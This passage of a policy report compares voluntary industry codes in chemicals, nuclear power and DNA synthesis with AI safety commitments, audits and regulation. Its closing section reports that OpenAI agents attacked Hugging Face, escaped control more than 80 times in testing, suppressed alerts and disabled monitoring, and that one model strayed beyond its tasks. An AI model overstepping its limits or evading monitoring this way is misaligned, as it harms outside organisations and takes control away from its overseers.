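AB 1405 comes close to the first half of this approach, but it could mislead buyers. Auditors must display their registration numbers on all advertising for covered audits, while the statement that registration is not an endorsement has to appear only on the agency's website. Many buyers will see the number and never read the statement, and may assume that the state has tested a firm that only filled in a form and paid a fee. The agency has until 2029 to prevent this, and could issue regulations requiring the statement in every advertisement.

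## When do voluntary industry codes change what companies do?

California's new laws let AI companies decide whether to hire an approved auditor. Companies could still agree on an industry code that requires outside checks. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and DNA-synthesis companies have tried to control dangerous work this way, with very different results.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 58% of Americans viewed the chemical industry unfavourably, up from 40% ten years earlier. Few distinguished between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public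 distrusts, according to a National Academies volume.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members had to keep reducing waste, but a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the industry association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code.

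King and Lenox tested the code using the reports that American plants must file on their toxic chemical releases. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals that are dangerous in small amounts, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

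Chemical companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies only on the few companies that joined or left. The safest reading is that the code did not speed up members' progress. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the code would have looked successful to anyone who examined only its members.

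Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join. A company that finds pollution unusually hard to reduce may join to get help, and its slow progress would not mean the code had failed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with this by looking at the other plants each company owned. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's pollution. The method fails if a technique developed at one plant makes it much cheaper to cut pollution at another.

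In the final version, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the code. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. King and Lenox suggest that a code could make matters worse because membership makes careful and careless companies look alike, and the careless ones can relax once neighbours and regulators stop pressing them.

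The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm other people. Chemical companies may have followed the parts of the code that protected them, much as German boiler owners welcomed an honest inspector.

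### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association announced that members would have to obtain certificates from independent auditors, which should have fixed the code's most obvious weakness. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

Third-party certification made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after certification was introduced. They found no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants.

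The auditors were probably checking the wrong thing. They confirmed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but a company with such a system could still pollute heavily. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI companies have the same limitation. Management certificates can still be useful, however. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the 2019 study, cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, a similar environmental standard, in which certified plants cut pollution more than others.

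Another possible explanation in the draft is that, by the time the auditors arrived, the law already required most of the activities in the Responsible Care code. Laws and regulations covered 13% of those activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting the legal minimum was not enough. According to a transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, INPO's founders admitted that the industry had "equated safety with compliance".

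INPO sends teams to inspect every plant. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know where a plant's problems are likely to be hidden. In 1991 INPO inspected each plant about every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors. INPO now also monitors plants between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a system that tracks component performance, each plant's power output and the number of incidents. A company can use it to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

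INPO has no legal power over its members, but a company that ignores it can face serious consequences. INPO can take a complaint to the company's board, and slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, mention changes of senior management as one result. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies during its first 15 years to shut plants or delay opening them until they had solved particular safety problems. INPO also rates each plant, and the industry's joint insurer considers the rating when setting premiums. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of the cases.

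Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and that authority grew stronger only after senior executives reviewed the arrangement. The executives had good reason to support INPO, because a second serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

The regulator, the NRC, also kept doing its own inspections. GAO found no evidence that it was relying on INPO's evaluations instead, although in 1982 it had cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC had also decided about 12 times in two years not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Operators still received the warnings, but the public did not, because INPO's reports are confidential. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already issued a warning.

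Researchers cannot measure INPO's effect as they measured Responsible Care's, because nearly every operator joined at about the same time, which left no group of non-members for comparison. The NRC was also tightening its rules during that period. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in a detailed study, and the plant shutdowns on INPO's record show that it could make companies take expensive steps. But researchers don't know how many accidents it prevented.

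### DNA-synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 some of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen their customers and the sequences they order. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes.

A code that covers most of an industry can still fail to stop a dangerous customer, who needs only one willing seller and can try companies outside the code if a member refuses the order. Those companies also save the cost of screening and can deliver faster, so each company that joins the code gives them a small advantage.

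Independent researchers at MIT later tested screening at 38 synthetic DNA companies, and 36 (95%) failed. The result doesn't account for market share, but it suggests that a promise to screen is weak evidence that a company screens well. Regular outside tests would have exposed the problem sooner. Universities and public laboratories buy a lot of synthetic DNA, so they could give every supplier a reason to improve by buying only from companies that pass.

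### The price of keeping a promise

A company that neglects a code saves some money, *c*. It risks a penalty, *L*, with a probability *p* of being caught, as an auditor does when it files a false report. It also bears a share, *s*, of the harm, *H*, that its carelessness can be expected to do to the whole industry. A company that thinks only about money will keep to the code when

*p* × *L* + *s* × *H* > *c*

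Suppose a chemical company can save $5 million a year by neglecting a safety code. The neglect adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the industry $2 billion in lost sales and new regulation, so the expected loss to the industry, *H*, is $20 million a year. If the company bears 5% of the industry's losses, neglect has an expected cost to it of $1 million and saves it $5 million. If an inspector also has a one-in-four chance of catching the company, and the penalty is $20 million, the expected cost of neglect rises to $6 million and the company does better to comply.

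Under Responsible Care, *p* and *L* were close to zero, and the trade association hoped that concern for the industry's reputation would be enough. Nuclear operators faced inspections, higher insurance premiums and a regulator that could close a plant. They also had more to lose from one another's accidents and less to gain from skimping on safety, because regulation limited competition between them.

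King and Lenox conclude that penalties probably have to come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses later research, adds that successful codes give members a forum for revising the rules. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a summary of a study of Responsible Care, says that most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody can compel those that refuse.

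AI differs from both industries. There are few leading developers, so each would bear a fairly large share of any public reaction against AI. But a developer that delays a model by six months may permanently lose customers, which makes *c* very large. It may even gain business from a rival's accident. Shared losses are therefore a weaker reason for restraint in AI than in nuclear power, so a code for AI companies would need stronger inspection and penalties.

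### The antitrust limit

Members of an industry code usually compete with one another, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to do. King and Lenox mention this as one reason the chemical association avoided explicit penalties.

The leading case for professional bodies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for work on price. The society argued that engineers who lowered their prices would do less careful work, making buildings and bridges less safe. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that competitors may not justify a ban on price competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, even if their concern for safety is sincere. It accepted that some ethical rules could be lawful, particularly where they help a market to work fairly.

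A society such as ACM or IEEE can therefore publish test methods, train auditors and set disclosure rules for its journals with little legal risk. Fixing auditors' fees would be much riskier. The flat fee in the Gujarat trial stopped audit firms from undercutting one another, but the regulator took part in that reform. If auditors agreed on a flat fee among themselves, they would be limiting price competition much as the engineers did, and for the same reason.

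An agreement by leading AI developers to delay their next models would carry even more legal risk, because it would restrict supply and the companies would have to defend it on safety grounds. A court might distinguish a narrow agreement about one dangerous ability from a general slowdown, but no company could be sure of that in advance. Legislators can remove the problem by imposing the delay or by clearly authorising companies to agree on one. An independent administrator also helps with less drastic arrangements, which is partly why Koivula and Tlaie want a non-profit to run their proposed fund for AI assessors.

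### The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's pledge

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks would be intolerable, and to support outside testing of its models. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

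The commitments changed what companies published. Most leading developers now have a written framework, and outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its stated policy. However, some signatories missed the February 2025 deadline and faced no penalty. Each company also chose its own thresholds and decided whether it had crossed them. Members of Responsible Care similarly set their own targets and graded their own progress.

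Anthropic had made a similar promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. It would pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that drops this promise. Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

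Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also pointed out that there were still no federal rules binding every developer. The first argument is reasonable, because a pause by one company does not stop its competitors from building the same thing. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the difference since then was that a pause would cost it more.

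The episode is probably the clearest evidence on voluntary commitments in AI so far. Anthropic gave up its promise openly and explained why, which is better than quietly ignoring it, but anyone who had relied on the promise could do nothing about the change. A joint commitment with penalties for companies that broke it could have met Anthropic's objection, but the Seoul commitments had no such penalties.

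### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

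Because the accord uses the word "or", a company could comply with a few days of tests on one model instead of an audit. The accord also doesn't specify who counts as independent or how much time or access the assessor should get. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited the accord when announcing its November agreements with outside evaluators, so it has had some influence.

A recent case shows the need for minimum terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then received only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators that follow AEF-1 must disclose the conditions in which they worked, so the shortfall became public, but the standard could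 not secure more time for SecureBio.

NPR also reports that the accord signalled no government regulation for now. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, INPO's members knew that the NRC could act if they did not, and companies that failed INPO's inspections had reason to fear the NRC's. President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, but an overseer without legal powers could do little more than embarrass a company, which may work while AI safety is in the news.

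### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks to society. A developer that does not sign the code must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

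The EU's AI Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. But a company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for serious risks, unless an exemption applies. Koivula and Tlaie write that the code requires independent assessments in certain situations, whereas NPR reports that EU law only recommends them, and both are partly right.

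A developer does not need outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed under the code. This avoids pointless repetition, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether the two models are similar enough. A developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. That exemption is hard to avoid while so few organisations can do the work, but it lets companies skip outside evaluation because of a shortage they could help to end by paying for more evaluators.

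The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In the inequality, *L* is therefore large enough to matter, but *p* is still unknown, because the Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026 and does not appear to have used it yet. The act applies even to Meta, which declined to sign the code, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. A company that leaves the EU code must therefore still obey the act, whereas a company that leaves the Seoul commitments has no further obligations under them.

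### Illinois's audit law

Illinois's SB 315 requires the AI developers it covers to undergo annual audits starting in 2028. A developer that dislikes its auditor's findings may be able to hire another auditor, but it will still need an audit every year. California's legislators dropped the same requirement from several bills.

A developer that launches a model every two or three months could release several between annual audits, so it would still need the separate reviews at each release that Brundage and colleagues propose.

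Illinois will start requiring audits a year before California requires auditors to register, so the first compulsory audits may take place before any state has an established way to identify bad auditors. There will be no record by which to judge the Illinois law until at least 2028.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also act after harm occurs, using laws that do not mention AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

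The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

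Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements or the people who saw them. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect it more than the fines.

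According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

If the first claim succeeds, a voluntary promise about safety could carry legal risk. A company that advertised a safeguard and did not maintain it could face a deception claim, even if it had never been obliged to offer it. This would give codes some of the enforcement they lack. But companies might respond by promising less, or wording their promises so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach.

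Companies might also disclose less. The complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor could conclude that anything it discloses may be used against it. Nuclear operators avoid this problem because INPO's reports are confidential, but the public learns less as a result. A legal duty to report incidents would work better, because a company could not protect itself by staying silent.

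### Self-regulation or statute

Supporters of self-regulation can argue that industry codes draw on more expertise than laws do and set higher standards. Legislators tend to write minimum requirements, which companies then treat as the goal, as nuclear operators did before 1979. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) aims higher than the law requires, and its inspectors have run reactors themselves. An AI code could be equally demanding and could change within weeks when someone discovers a new kind of failure, while a legislature might take years. It could also cover companies in countries whose governments would never agree on a treaty. Companies sometimes restrain themselves without a law. ITPro reports that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

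That decision fits the pattern in the chemical industry, where members had fewer accidents but did not pollute less. A model that ignores its instructions endangers the company that runs it, just as a chemical accident does. Codes will probably do less to prevent misuse by strangers or to encourage safety measures that would mainly help a competitor.

One argument for statute is that it can bind developers that would never sign a code, and they cannot withdraw from it when competition increases. A law can also give evaluators more power in dealing with companies. If it entitled them to 20 days, for example, they would not have to accept four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power", and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

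Statutes also have weaknesses. Lawmakers may require a test that soon becomes useless, or defer too much to the companies they regulate. A state can do little about a developer that does no business there. A law that requires only a certificate may achieve no more than the chemical industry's certificates did.

The legal scholar Lesley McAllister describes several ways governments can use private rules, including adopting a private standard into law, endorsing an industry's self-regulation and requiring independent verification. For AI, a legislature could make the audit compulsory, guarantee auditors access and set the penalty, while leaving the test methods to a code that specialists revise often. The NRC's experience suggests that a government relying on such a code should keep its own inspectors and publish their findings, even when the industry already knows them.
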